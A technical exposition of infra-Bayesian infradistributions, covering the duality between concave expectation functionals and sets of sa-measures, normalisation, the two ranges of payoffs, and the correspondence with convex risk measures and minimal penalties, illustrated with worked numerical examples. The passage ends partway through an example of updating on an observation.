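In the first version, from 2020, X is a compact metric space and a payoff is a continuous function on X with values in [0, 1]. An infradistribution is a functional h on these payoffs that is increasing, concave and uniformly continuous, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. If a continuous function f takes a value outside [0, 1], h(f) = −∞ by convention. This convention makes h a concave function on the whole space of continuous functions, which is the setting of the standard theorems.

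The set H consists of sa-measures. Any signed measure m is a difference m₊ − m₋ of two non-negative measures concentrated on disjoint parts of X. The pair (m, b) is an sa-measure if b is at least the total negative mass, m₋(1). Equivalently, m(f) + b ≥ 0 for every payoff f. The worst payoff for m would be 1 where m is negative and 0 elsewhere, which gives −m₋(1), and continuous payoffs can bring m(f) arbitrarily close to this value.

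A set H of sa-measures is an infradistribution if it meets five conditions:

1. H is non-empty, closed and convex.
2. H is upper complete: adding any sa-measure to an element of H gives another element of H.
3. The minimal points of H are a-measures, so their measures have no negative part.
4. The lowest value that H gives to the payoff 0 is 0, and the lowest value that it gives to the payoff 1 is 1.
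5. The lowest value of m(f) + b over H is a uniformly continuous function of f.

A "bounded" infradistribution also has an upper limit on the mass of its minimal points.

### Upper completion and minimal points

Different sets of sa-measures can give every payoff the same lowest value, just as different penalties can represent the same risk measure. To get one set for each functional, Diffractor and Kosoy choose the largest. Closing a set or adding mixtures of its elements doesn't change these lowest values, because m(f) + b depends linearly and continuously on the pair (m, b). Including the sum of an element M and an sa-measure doesn't change them either, because the sum gives every payoff at least as high a value as M does.

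The upper completion of a set B contains every sum of an element of B and an sa-measure. If B is closed and convex, its upper completion contains every pair that can be added to B without lowering the value of any payoff. Two different closed, convex, upper complete sets therefore assign different values to at least one payoff.

A minimal point of H is an element that is not the sum of another element of H and a non-zero sa-measure. Every element M = (m, b) of H is the sum of a minimal point and a possibly zero sa-measure. The elements of H that give M when an sa-measure is added have constants of at most b, and the positive parts of their measures have mass at most m₊(1) + 2b. When X is compact, these bounds make the set of such elements compact, and Zorn's lemma then gives a minimal point in it. The minimal points are therefore enough to determine h.

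If X has a single outcome, a payoff is a number f and a measure is a number m, so H is a region of the plane. Let

h(f) = min { 2f, ½ + ½f }.

This function is increasing and concave, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Its two pieces correspond to the a-measures (2, 0) and (½, ½), and they meet at f = ⅓, where h is ⅔. Because the pieces are straight, an affine function lies above h on [0, 1] if it does so at 0, ⅓ and 1. The set H therefore consists of the pairs with

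b ≥ 0, m/3 + b ≥ ⅔ and m + b ≥ 1.

The minimal points form the line segment from (2, 0) to (½, ½), and every other point in the set is a minimal point plus an sa-measure. For example, (3, 0) is (2, 0) plus (1, 0), and (0, 1) is (½, ½) plus (−½, ½).

The pair (0, 1) shows why this version needs signed measures even though the minimal points have none. It values every payoff at 1, which is at least ½ + ½f when f ≤ 1, so including it in H changes no value. But (0, 1) minus (½, ½) has a negative measure, and adding a-measures to the segment can't produce (0, 1). If upper completion used only a-measures, H with (0, 1) and H without it would be different sets for the same h.

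### Any bounded continuous payoff

In the later version, X is a Polish space, meaning it has a complete metric and a countable set of points that come arbitrarily close to every point. All compact metric spaces are Polish, and so are the natural numbers and the set of probability measures on any Polish space.

Open subsets of a Polish space are also Polish, which helps with updating. An observation gives each outcome x a likelihood L(x) between 0 and 1, and the outcomes with L(x) > 0 remain possible. If L is continuous, these outcomes form an open set, which may not be compact even if X is. The first version therefore had to add the boundary points back in, while the later version can use the open set directly.

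A payoff is now any bounded continuous function, including negative ones. The functional h must be increasing, concave and Lipschitz, have compact almost-support, and satisfy h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Its counterpart H is a closed, convex set of a-measures with the same normalisation. H must also have "projected compactness", meaning that some compact set contains all the measures m that occur in H.

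Upper completion becomes much simpler. A pair (m, b) is a harmless addition only if m(f) + b ≥ 0 for every payoff f. If m(f) is not 0 for some f, a large multiple of f or of −f violates this inequality. Hence m = 0 and b ≥ 0, so a harmless addition can only raise the constant. Keeping m fixed and lowering b as far as possible within H gives a minimal point, so Zorn's lemma is not needed.

In the one-outcome example, suppose that h(f) = min { 2f, ½ + ½f } now applies to all real f. Large positive payoffs rule out every m below ½, and large negative payoffs rule out every m above 2. What remains of H is

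½ ≤ m ≤ 2 and b ≥ (2 − m)/3.

The minimal points are the same segment as before. The pair (0, 1) is no longer in the set because it gives the payoff 3 a value of 1, which is below h(3) = 2. The pair (3, 0) is also no longer in the set because it gives the payoff −1 a value of −3, which is below h(−1) = −2.

An intermediate version would allow all non-negative bounded payoffs. The harmless additions would then be the a-measures, because the payoff 0 forces b ≥ 0 and large payoffs force m to be non-negative. Diffractor recalls that the two authors changed their minds about three times over which kind of upper completion to use.

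The conditions on h and H correspond as follows.

| Condition on h | Condition on H, payoffs in [0, 1] | Condition on H, all bounded continuous payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Concave | Closed and convex | Closed and convex |
| Increasing | All minimal points are a-measures | All elements are a-measures |
| Range of payoffs | Adding any sa-measure stays in H | Raising b stays in H |
| h(0) = 0 | Lowest b is 0 | Lowest b is 0 |
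| h(1) = 1 | Lowest m(1) + b is 1 | Lowest m(1) + b is 1 |
| Continuity | Uniform continuity, imposed directly; for bounded infradistributions, Lipschitz continuity matches a limit on the mass of minimal points | Lipschitz continuity and compact almost-support together match projected compactness |

The first row is looser than the others because h would be concave even if H were not convex, since the infimum of any family of affine functions is concave. Recovering H from h requires H to be closed and convex.

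### The duality theorem

In both versions, the theorem says that the infradistributions defined as functionals correspond one to one with those defined as sets. The two directions are

h(f) = inf over (m, b) in H of { m(f) + b }

and

H = { (m, b) : b ≥ (h′)\*(m) }, where h′(f) = −h(−f).

Applying one formula and then the other returns the original object. The star denotes the convex conjugate, so

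(h′)\*(m) = sup over f of { m(f) − h′(f) } = sup over f of { m(f) + h(−f) } = sup over f of { h(f) − m(f) }.

The last step replaces f by −f. So the conjugate at m is the smallest constant term for which the affine function with slope m lies on or above h, as in the example of the parabola. The outer minus sign in h′ turns a concave function into a convex one, and the inner one means that the formula contains the conjugate at m instead of −m.

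In the one-outcome example with m = 1, the difference h(f) − f is largest at f = ⅓, where it equals ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓. The pair (1, ⅓) is therefore a minimal point and lies on the segment, as expected.

### From the set to the functional

A set H that meets the conditions defines a functional h(f) as the infimum of m(f) + b over all (m, b) in H. Each function f ↦ m(f) + b is affine, so h is concave. The a-measures in H alone determine h, and for an a-measure m(f) + b never decreases as f increases, so h is increasing. The normalisation of H means that h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, and the continuity conditions on H imply those on h.

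In the [0, 1] version, upper completeness also makes the expectation of f equal to −∞ if f takes any value outside [0, 1]. Let δₓ be the measure with mass 1 at x. If f(x) > 1, adding t times the sa-measure (−δₓ, 1) to an element of H changes the value it assigns to f by t(1 − f(x)), which falls without bound as t grows. If f(x) < 0, adding t times (δₓ, 0) changes that value by t f(x), which also falls without bound.

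It remains to recover H from h. Every (m, b) in H satisfies m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for all f, so it satisfies b ≥ (h′)\*(m). For the converse, suppose that (m₀, b₀) is not in H. Since H is closed and convex, the Hahn–Banach theorem, which extends the separating hyperplane theorem to infinite dimensions, provides a continuous function g and a number c with

m₀(g) + cb₀ < inf over (m, b) in H of { m(g) + cb }.

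In the [0, 1] version, m(g) + cb cannot be negative for any sa-measure. Otherwise adding large multiples of that sa-measure to an element of H would push the right side down to −∞. Applying this to (δₓ, 0) gives g(x) ≥ 0, and applying it to (−δₓ, 1) gives g(x) ≤ c. If c were 0, g would be 0 everywhere and the strict inequality would fail. So c is positive, and f = g/c is a payoff with values in [0, 1]. Dividing the inequality by c gives

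m₀(f) + b₀ < h(f),

which means that b₀ is smaller than (h′)\*(m₀). The formula for H therefore excludes (m₀, b₀), as required.

In the later version, upper completeness only gives c ≥ 0. If c > 0, the same division works, with no restriction on the range of f. If c = 0, the inequality becomes m₀(g) < r, where r is the infimum of m(g) over H. The published proof leaves this case to the reader, but it takes one more step. Every constant in H is non-negative, so h(tg) ≥ tr for every t > 0. But m₀(tg) + b₀ is less than tr when t is large enough, so (m₀, b₀) violates the formula at the payoff tg. This step works only because the later version allows payoffs of any size.

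### From the functional to the set

Given h, we define H as the set of pairs (m, b) that satisfy m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every payoff f. For each f, this condition describes a closed half-space. H is the intersection of these half-spaces, so it is closed and convex.

The infimum over H equals h by the Fenchel–Moreau theorem. In the [0, 1] version this is immediate, because h is continuous on its range of payoffs and every continuous linear functional on C(X), the space of continuous functions on X, is a signed measure. On a non-compact space, some continuous linear functionals are not signed measures, and Diffractor later described the original duality result for Polish spaces as subtly wrong and repaired it with a different topology on the payoffs. Since the infimum over H equals h, the normalisation of H follows from that of h.

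The remaining conditions for payoffs in [0, 1] hold because h is increasing. Since h(f) ≥ h(0) = 0, every pair (m, b) in H satisfies m(f) + b ≥ 0 for all payoffs f, so it is an sa-measure. Since h(f) ≤ h(1) = 1, the pair (0, 1) is in H, so H is not empty. Adding an sa-measure to an element of H never lowers m(f) + b for any payoff f, so H is upper complete.

The minimal points take more work. Let (m, b) be in H and suppose that m has a negative part. The claim is that the a-measure (m₊, b − m₋(1)) also belongs to H. For any payoff f, raise f towards 1 on the part of X where m is negative, and leave it nearly unchanged elsewhere. Call the resulting continuous payoff g. Because h is increasing,

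h(f) ≤ h(g) ≤ m(g) + b.

We can choose g to bring the right side arbitrarily close to m₊(f) − m₋(1) + b, which is the new pair's value at f. The new pair therefore lies on or above h everywhere and belongs to H. The old pair was not minimal, because it equals the new one plus the non-zero sa-measure (−m₋, m₋(1)).

In the one-outcome example, this step takes (−1, 2) to (0, 1), which is an a-measure but still not minimal. Subtracting (−½, ½) then gives (½, ½).

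In the later version, every element of H is an a-measure. The payoff 0 forces b ≥ 0, and the argument that removes non-positive slopes in Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin's derivation of the penalty also shows that m has no negative part. Their next step, which removes slopes with a mass other than 1, has no counterpart here because it requires cash additivity.

Diffractor and Kosoy suspect that someone in convex analysis has already proved their first three theorems in greater generality. Those theorems describe the linear functions that are non-negative on all sa-measures, establish that minimal points exist, and show that different sets of minimal points give different values. They do claim that attaching extra data to sets of probability distributions to obtain a consistent update rule is new. Penalty functions had attached numbers to probability measures since at least 2002, so the claim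 has to rest on how Diffractor and Kosoy use this pairing.

### What normalisation requires

Write an a-measure as (λμ, b), where μ is a probability measure and λ the mass. It values the payoff 0 at b and the payoff 1 at λ + b. The conditions h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 therefore mean that every a-measure in H satisfies

b ≥ 0 and λ + b ≥ 1,

and that neither bound could be any higher. In the one-outcome example, (2, 0) attains the first bound and (½, ½) the second. No pair in H attains both.

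Projected compactness guarantees that some element of H attains each bound. If a sequence of pairs in H has constants tending to 0, their measures lie in a compact set, so a subsequence of the measures converges to some measure m, and (m, 0) belongs to H because H is closed. The same argument works for λ + b. In the [0, 1] version, an unbounded infradistribution may approach the bound b = 0 without attaining it. For h(f) = √f on a single outcome, the smallest constant for a slope λ ≥ ½ is 1/(4λ), which tends to 0 as λ grows but is never 0.

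If a set meets every condition except normalisation, a shift and a rescaling will usually supply it. Let E(0) and E(1) be the lowest values that the set gives to the payoffs 0 and 1. Each pair (m, b) is replaced by

(m, b − E(0)) / (E(1) − E(0)).

If the speaker in the introduction's coin example always says "tails", then after the coin lands heads, the first environment leads to a reward of 0 and the second to a reward of 1. These two rewards are the outcomes. The first environment gives mass ½ to reward 0 with constant 0.5, and the second gives mass ½ to reward 1 with constant 0.25, so E(0) = 0.25 and E(1) = 0.75. Subtracting 0.25 from the constants and then doubling the masses and constants gives mass 1 on reward 0 with constant 0.5, and mass 1 on reward 1 with constant 0.

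The rescaling fails only if E(0) = E(1). In that case the set has a single minimal point, of the form (0, b), and the worst-case value is the same for every payoff. Diffractor and Kosoy compare this to conditioning on an event of probability 0.

For payoffs in [0, 1], the payoffs 0 and 1 are the worst and the best possible, so the normalisation resembles rescaling a utility function to the unit interval. Once payoffs can take any value, 1 is no longer special. Diffractor concedes that sending 1 to 1 then becomes more arbitrary and mentions two alternatives: sending −1 to −1, or requiring h to have slope 1 at 0 in the direction of larger constants. In the one-outcome example, both alternatives would replace h by

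h(f)/2 = min { f, ¼ + ¼f }.

The masses at the ends of the segment would then be 1 and ¼ instead of 2 and ½, so the mass of a minimal point depends partly on convention. For a cash-additive h with h(0) = 0, all three rules agree, because h(c) = c for every constant c.

### Why the range of payoffs changed

The wider range also has other costs. It makes h carry information that an agent with utilities in [0, 1] never uses. For instance, adding a third piece to the one-outcome example gives

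min { 2f, ½ + ½f, 1 },

which agrees with the original function on [0, 1] but values the payoff 3 at 1 instead of 2. In the later version these are two different infradistributions. Diffractor also mentions a class called isotonic infradistributions, which is linked to scoring rules that reward honest forecasts and behaves well only for payoffs in [0, 1].

Ordinary probability theory takes expectations of functions with any range, though, and a generalisation of it should too. The later version also avoids signed measures, for which a standard metric for weak convergence fails. Neither version admits discontinuous payoffs, so an event has a value of its own only if the function that is 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere is continuous. For infinite sequences of observations drawn from a finite set, that function is continuous for any event decided by finitely many observations. Diffractor considered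 admitting all bounded measurable payoffs but decided against it, because H would then have to include finitely additive measures.

Diffractor made the change mainly because several operations on infradistributions work better with the wider range, and only after a month of attempts to make them work in [0, 1]. One of these operations, the supremum, combines two hypotheses by keeping only the pairs in both of their sets.

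A small calculation shows how much the range of payoffs matters here. Suppose that one hypothesis is certain of outcome x and the other is certain of a different outcome y. In the later version, every pair in the first set has the measure δₓ and every pair in the second has δ_y, so the sets have nothing in common and the contradiction is plain. In the [0, 1] version, both sets contain (0, 1) and (δₓ + δ_y, 0), and the pairs they share define the infradistribution

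h(f) = min { f(x) + f(y), 1 }.

A payoff of 0.4 at both outcomes is worth 0.4 under either hypothesis, but 0.8 under their combination.

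## Is the constant term the penalty, and with which sign?

If h is cash additive and applies to every bounded continuous payoff, the constant b of a minimal point (Q, b) equals the minimal penalty of Q. It has a plus sign in the utility form h and a minus sign in the formula for ρ. Neither this identity nor the comparisons that follow from it appear in the works discussed so far, so we derive them from the definitions and cite a source wherever one supplies a step.

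### The identity

The smallest constant that H allows for a measure m is the convex conjugate (h′)\*(m), where h′(f) = −h(−f). Since h = −ρ, this auxiliary function is h′(f) = ρ(−f), the risk measure written as a function of losses instead of payoffs. For a probability measure Q, the definition of the conjugate therefore gives

(h′)\*(Q) = sup over f of { E_Q[f] − ρ(−f) } = sup over f of { E_Q[−f] − ρ(f) },

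where the second form replaces f by −f. It is already the formula with which Föllmer and Knispel define the minimal penalty. Writing −h for ρ gives

(h′)\*(Q) = sup over f of { h(f) − E_Q[f] } = α_min(Q).

The condition b ≥ (h′)\*(Q), which decides whether (Q, b) belongs to H, is therefore the condition b ≥ α_min(Q).

Measures with a mass other than 1 still have to be excluded. For a cash-additive h, the supremum of h(f) − m(f) is infinite unless m(1) = 1, as the derivation of the penalty through conjugates showed. No finite b satisfies the condition for such a measure, so

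H = { (Q, b) : Q is a probability measure and b ≥ α_min(Q) }.

The minimal points, whose constants cannot be lowered within H, are thus exactly the pairs (Q, α_min(Q)) with finite penalty.

We can check this in the entropic example with two equally likely outcomes, where Q = (0.9, 0.1) has penalty 0.368. The payoff f = (0, log 9), or about (0, 2.197), has value h(f) = −log(5/9) ≈ 0.588 and expectation 0.220 under Q. Adding the constant 0.3 to this expectation gives 0.520, which is below h(f), so (Q, 0.3) is not in H. Adding the penalty 0.368 instead gives 0.588, which equals h(f).

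Without cash additivity, the conjugate still gives the smallest constant for each measure, but the measures can have any mass. Delbaen (2022), in *Convex Increasing Functionals on C_b(X) Spaces*, studies the convex form of such functionals and represents F(f) as the supremum of μ(f) − F\*(μ) over non-negative measures μ. If F = h′, then F\*(μ) is the constant that infra-Bayesian theory attaches to μ.

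### Why the sign is plus

The penalty α(Q) raises the value that the model Q assigns to each payoff by a fixed amount, which makes Q less likely to be the worst case. It penalizes the model, not the holder, although the word "penalty" may suggest a number that lowers the value of a position. The constant of an a-measure also raises the value of each payoff by a fixed amount, and both numbers enter the infimum in the same way. The a-measure's constant is interpreted differently, as value secured in branches that the agent has already left behind.

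In the formula for ρ, both the expectation and the constant change sign, so the constant term is −α. In the earlier example with a good and a bad outcome, the second measure has penalty 2 in both the utility form and the risk form. Under that measure, the payoff (10, 0) has a value of 1 + 2 = 3 in utility form and a capital requirement of −1 − 2 = −3 in risk form.

A best-case theory would attach −α to Q. Diffractor and Kosoy briefly introduce such a theory and call its objects ultradistributions. The function h′ is the best-case counterpart of h, and reversing the signs in the representation of h gives

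h′(f) = sup over Q of { E_Q[f] − α_min(Q) }.

An infradistribution also requires b ≥ 0, whereas a convex risk measure may have negative penalties. The lowest penalty is h(0), so the two conventions agree if ρ(0) = 0. *Characterization of the minimal penalty of a convex risk measure* calls such a risk measure normalised. Any other convex risk measure can be normalised by subtracting h(0) from h and from every penalty. The general normalisation of infradistributions also divides by E(1) − E(0), but this difference is 1 for a cash-additive h.

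### The smallest penalty gives the largest set

H is the epigraph of α_min, the region on and above its graph. The minimal points of H form the graph. H is convex because α_min is convex, and closed because α_min is lower semicontinuous with respect to weak convergence. Raising b moves a point straight up, so the point stays in H.

Let α be any penalty that represents h, and let B be the region on and above its graph. Since α ≥ α_min, B is a subset of H. Adding mixtures and limits of elements of B leaves the lowest value of every payoff unchanged, so the closed convex hull of B still represents h. The hull is also upper complete. By the duality theorem, h has only one closed, convex, upper complete set, so the hull must be H. Therefore α is minimal if and only if B is closed and convex.

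B is not convex in the example with a good and a bad outcome. The original penalty there is finite only when the bad outcome has probability q = 0.5 or q = 0.9, so B consists of two vertical half-lines, which start at heights 0 and 2. Their convex hull is the strip between them on and above the line 5q − 2.5, which is the minimal penalty found earlier.

Cuchiero, Gazzani and Klein (2022), in *Risk measures under model uncertainty*, give an example in which only closedness fails. X is the interval [0, 1]. With 1 added to each of their penalties so that h(0) = 0, the penalty is

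α(Q) = 1 if Q has a density, and α(Q) = 0 otherwise.

This function is convex, because a mixture with positive weights has a density only if both of its components do. But it is not lower semicontinuous. The distribution that puts equal mass on n evenly spaced points of the interval has penalty 0, and as n grows it converges weakly to the uniform distribution, which has penalty 1. Closing B adds (Q, 0) for every Q with a density, so the minimal penalty is 0 everywhere. For a continuous payoff, both penalties give h(f) = min f.

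The choice of penalty matters when one operates on the penalty directly. Cuchiero and colleagues compare two ways of making a risk measure ignore events that have probability 0 under a reference measure P. One can change a payoff on such events and take the lowest risk that results, or one can discard every Q that gives such an event positive probability. In their example, with P uniform and the same shift of the penalties, the first method values a sure payoff k at k. The second also gives k with the minimal penalty, but it gives k + 1 with the penalty α, because it discards the measures with penalty 0. More generally, they prove that the methods agree on a compact space if the penalty is convex and weakly lower semicontinuous.

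Combining infradistributions requires the same care. The supremum of two infradistributions keeps only the pairs that belong to both sets, so for cash-additive hypotheses it takes the larger of the two minimal penalties at each Q. Suppose one hypothesis represents complete uncertainty about the outcome in [0, 1], with h(f) = min f, and the other specifies the uniform distribution. The point masses alone are enough to represent the first hypothesis, but their intersection with the set containing only the uniform distribution is empty. The full set H for the first hypothesis contains every probability measure, so using it correctly gives the uniform distribution as the intersection.

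### Recognising a cash-additive infradistribution

For an infradistribution on all bounded continuous payoffs, Diffractor and Kosoy prove that three conditions are equivalent:

1. h(c) = c for every real number c.
2. Every minimal point has mass 1.
3. h(f + c) = h(f) + c for every payoff f and every real number c.

The first condition is enough for the earlier argument against masses other than 1. If h(c) = c for every real c, then h(c) − m(c) = c(1 − m(1)) has no upper bound unless m(1) = 1. So every element of H has mass 1, including those that are not minimal.

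If every minimal point has mass 1, adding c to a payoff raises the value under each minimal point by c. The infimum over the minimal points therefore also rises by c, which is the third condition. Setting f = 0 there and using h(0) = 0 gives the first condition.

The first condition is the easiest to check because it involves only constant payoffs. The one-outcome example h(f) = min { 2f, ½ + ½f } fails it, since h(3) = 2 and h(−1) = −2. A minimal point with mass ½ makes the value at 3 too low, and one with mass 2 makes the value at −1 too low.

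Diffractor and Kosoy call an infradistribution crisp if

h(c + af) = c + ah(f) for every real c and every a ≥ 0,

and prove that this holds if and only if every minimal point has mass 1 and constant 0. The condition combines cash additivity, the case a = 1, with positive homogeneity, the case c = 0. Their proof for the homogeneous part separates two convex sets by a hyperplane. A shorter proof uses the scaling argument for coherent risk measures, which works for measures of any mass. Under positive homogeneity, the smallest constant for a measure is either 0 or infinite, so every minimal point has b = 0. Conversely, if all the constants are 0, multiplying a payoff by a ≥ 0 multiplies its value by a.

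A crisp infradistribution is thus a coherent risk measure in utility form. The measures of its minimal points form the maximal representing set, but smaller sets may represent the same h. For example, let C be a compact set of outcomes and let h(f) be the lowest value of f on C. The point masses on C already represent h, but the minimal points of h include every probability measure concentrated on C, each with constant 0.

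The correspondences for cash-additive functionals on bounded continuous payoffs are as follows.

| Convex risk measure | Infradistribution |
|---|---|
| Utility form h = −ρ | Expectation functional h |
| Cash additivity | Mass 1 at every minimal point |
| Normalised, ρ(0) = 0 | Infimum of b equal to 0 |
| Minimal penalty α_min(Q) | Constant b of the minimal point with measure Q |
| Domain of the penalty | Set of measures that occur in H |
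| Graph of α_min where it is finite | Set of minimal points |
| Region on and above that graph | H |
| Non-minimal penalty | Smaller set with H as its closed, convex, upper complete hull |
| Coherent | Crisp |
| Acceptance set | Payoffs that every element of H values at 0 or more |

### The match on compact spaces

The table compares individual objects and leaves open whether every normalised convex risk measure satisfies the continuity conditions for an infradistribution. If X is a compact metric space, it does. The following three kinds of object then correspond one to one:

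- increasing, concave, cash-additive functionals h on the continuous payoffs, with h(0) = 0
- convex, weakly lower semicontinuous penalties on the probability measures, with lowest value 0
- infradistributions on the continuous payoffs whose minimal points all have mass 1

To get from the functionals to the infradistributions, we have to check the Lipschitz condition and compact almost-support. For any payoffs f and g, f is at most g plus the sure amount max |f − g|. Monotonicity and cash additivity then give

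h(f) ≤ h(g) + max |f − g|.

Swapping f and g gives the reverse bound, so h is Lipschitz. Compact almost-support holds because X can serve as the compact set, and payoffs that agree on X are identical. Conversely, an infradistribution whose minimal points all have mass 1 is cash additive by the equivalence above. The penalties correspond to the sets H because a function is convex and lower semicontinuous when the region on and above its graph is convex and closed.

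On a compact space, the probability measures form a weakly compact set, so for each continuous payoff f some Q attains the minimum of E_Q[f] + α_min(Q). *Representation of increasing convex functionals with countably additive measures* (2015) uses the convex sign convention and represents a wider class of functionals on continuous payoffs as maxima that are attained.

The comparison must use the same payoffs on both sides. A risk measure defined on all bounded measurable payoffs can be restricted to the continuous ones, but its minimal penalty may then fall because the supremum covers fewer payoffs. Cuchiero and colleagues state that the two suprema agree on a compact space. This is true if h is continuous from below, meaning that whenever payoffs increase to a limit at every outcome, their values under h tend to the value of the limit. Cuchiero and colleagues assume this when they introduce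 the minimal penalty, but not every convex risk measure satisfies it.

Let P be the uniform distribution on [0, 1], and let h(f) be the essential minimum of f, the largest number that f falls below with probability 0. If discontinuous payoffs are allowed, the penalty of a point mass at x is infinite. The payoff that is −t at x and 0 elsewhere has value 0, because P gives x probability 0, but its expectation under the point mass is −t, and t can be arbitrarily large. For a continuous f, the essential minimum is the ordinary minimum, which is never more than f(x). The supremum of h(f) − f(x) over continuous payoffs is therefore 0, and the infradistribution contains the point mass with constant 0.

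A formula given by Föllmer and Knispel explains the difference. For continuous payoffs, the penalty of Q is the lowest minimal penalty among all finitely additive probability measures that give each continuous payoff the same expectation as Q. *Characterization of the minimal penalty of a convex risk measure* shows that, for this worst-case risk measure, the minimal penalty is 0 for every finitely additive probability measure that gives probability 0 to the null sets of P. Some of these measures concentrate so closely around x that every continuous f has expectation f(x). The point mass at x gives the same expectations, so its penalty for continuous payoffs is also 0.

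Lower semicontinuity also has different meanings in the two theories. For example, the penalty that is 0 for measures with a density and infinite for all others is lower semicontinuous when densities converge in the L¹ norm, the condition in *Characterization of the minimal penalty of a convex risk measure*, but not under weak convergence, because measures with densities can converge weakly to a point mass. So this penalty can be minimal among measures with densities for measurable payoffs without being minimal for continuous ones.

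### What payoffs between 0 and 1 leave out

In the first version of infra-Bayesian theory, h applies only to continuous payoffs with values in [0, 1]. The smallest constant for Q is then

sup over f with values in [0, 1] of { h(f) − E_Q[f] }.

This supremum covers fewer payoffs than the one that defines α_min(Q), so the constant can be smaller than the penalty. The constant is at most 1, even if the penalty is infinite, because h(f) ≤ 1 and E_Q[f] ≥ 0 for every payoff f in this supremum.

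In the two-outcome entropic example, let Q give the first outcome probability q. By cash additivity, h(f) − E_Q[f] depends only on the difference d between the second payoff and the first. It is largest at

d = log(q/(1 − q)).

For q = 0.9, the optimal difference is log 9 ≈ 2.197, but payoffs in [0, 1] can differ by at most 1. The best available payoff is (0, 1). Its value is 0.380 and its expectation under Q is 0.1, so the constant is 0.280 instead of 0.368. The optimal difference lies between −1 and 1 only if q is between 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.269 and e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731.

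| Probability q of the first outcome | Minimal penalty | Constant with payoffs in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.280 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.380 |

For q = 0.9, the pair (Q, 0.280) belongs to H but is not a minimal point. It is the sum

((0.9, 0.1), 0.280) = ((0.731, 0.269), 0.111) + ((0.169, −0.169), 0.169).

The last pair is an sa-measure because its constant equals its negative mass. The first pair on the right is a minimal point, the tangent to h at the payoff (0, 1). The same decomposition works for every q above 0.731 and, with the outcomes exchanged, for every q below 0.269. The minimal points that remain are those with q between 0.269 and 0.731, and their constants are still the relative entropies.

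There is a general formula behind these numbers. When X is compact, the set H for payoffs in [0, 1] consists of all sums of an sa-measure and an element of the set H for unrestricted payoffs. To move from a probability measure Q′ to Q, the sa-measure needs a constant at least as large as the negative mass of Q − Q′, which is the total variation distance between them. The smallest constant for Q is therefore

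min over Q′ of { α_min(Q′) + total variation distance between Q and Q′ }.

For q = 0.9, the minimum is at q′ = 0.731, where it equals 0.111 + 0.169 = 0.280. If h is the ordinary expectation under a single P, only P has a finite penalty, so the constant for Q is the distance between Q and P. With P = (½, ½) and Q = (0.9, 0.1), the constant is 0.4, while the penalty of Q is infinite.

Because the large penalties disappear, different risk measures can have the same infradistribution in this version. Suppose we keep the entropic penalty for q between 0.269 and 0.731 and make it infinite elsewhere. This doesn't change the risk measure for any payoff with values in [0, 1], because the minimising measure for every such payoff has q in that range. But the payoff (0, 10) is worth 0.693 under the original risk measure and 10 · 0.269 + 0.111 ≈ 2.80 under the altered one.

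How much is lost depends on the unit of account. If θ in the entropic risk measure is 5 instead of 1, a payoff difference of 1 counts as much as a difference of 5 did before, and the minimal points cover all q between about 0.007 and 0.993. Nothing is lost with a coherent risk measure, because every bounded payoff has the form c + ag with a ≥ 0 and g between 0 and 1, and the payoff's value is c + ah(g).

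The simple test for cash additivity fails on [0, 1] as well. Let μ be a probability measure, let x be an outcome to which it gives probability less than 1, and let

h(f) = min { E_μ[f], 2f(x) }.

Suppose that there are two equally likely outcomes, x and y, and let h(f) = min { ½f(x) + ½f(y), 2f(x) }. This functional is increasing, concave and Lipschitz, and h(c) = min { c, 2c } = c for every constant c in [0, 1]. However, adding a constant to a payoff does not always raise its value by that constant. If f is 0 at x and ½ at y, then h(f) = min { ¼, 0 } = 0, but h(f + ½) = min { ¾, 1 } = ¾ instead of ½. One of the minimal points, (2δₓ, 0), has mass 2.

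The earlier proof used very large positive and negative constants. If c is restricted to [0, 1], the inequality λc + b ≥ c requires only b ≥ 0 and λ + b ≥ 1, which every infradistribution already satisfies. With unrestricted payoffs, the inequality fails at c = −1, since h(−1) = −2.

Mass 1 at every minimal point is still equivalent to cash additivity on [0, 1], provided that we require h(f + c) = h(f) + c whenever both f and f + c have values in that interval. If every minimal point has mass 1, the equation follows as before. For the converse, take a payoff f with values strictly between 0 and 1, bounded away from both ends, and a pair (m, b) in H that attains h(f). For small c of either sign,

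h(f) + c = h(f + c) ≤ m(f + c) + b = h(f) + cm(1).

A positive c gives m(1) ≥ 1 and a negative c gives m(1) ≤ 1, so m has mass 1. Payoffs like f come arbitrarily close to every payoff in [0, 1], and h is continuous, so the pairs of mass 1 determine h. H is then the upper completion of these pairs, and every minimal point of H is one of them.

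## What does the constant mean when the measure does not have mass one?

For a cash-additive h, every measure in H has mass 1 and its smallest constant is the minimal penalty. Without cash additivity, the smallest constant for a measure m is still the conjugate value

b = sup over f of { h(f) − m(f) },

but m may now have any mass λ. Writing m = λμ, with μ a probability measure, does not turn b into a penalty on μ, because the same μ can occur with several masses and a different constant for each. In the one-outcome example h(f) = min { 2f, ½ + ½f }, there is only one probability measure, so a penalty function would consist of a single number. Yet the minimal points of H have every mass from ½ to 2, and the constant for mass λ is (2 − λ)/3.

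We can take the mass outside,

λE_μ[f] + b = λ(E_μ[f] + b/λ),

so that b/λ looks like a penalty on μ. In the example, however, b/λ is 0 for mass 2, ⅓ for mass 1 and 1 for mass ½, so it still depends on the mass. The formula for b does not explain what the two numbers mean. That depends on how the pair arose.

### How an observation changes the mass

In infra-Bayesian theory, updating on an observation produces masses other than 1 even if every pair starts with mass 1 and constant 0. Let L be 1 on the outcomes that remain possible and 0 on the excluded ones, and let g(x) be the utility credited to an excluded outcome x. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* gives the update, before renormalisation, as

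(m, b) ↦ (mL, b + m((1 − L)g)).

The new measure is m restricted to the remaining outcomes. The new constant is the old constant plus the expected utility of the excluded outcomes.

Suppose that there are three outcomes and that a crisp infradistribution has two extreme points, the probability measures

μ₁ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and μ₂ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

The agent observes that the outcome is one of the first two and credits the third with utility 0.5. Under μ₁ the third outcome contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and under μ₂ it contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The updated pairs are

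(0.5, 0.3; b = 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3; b = 0.25),

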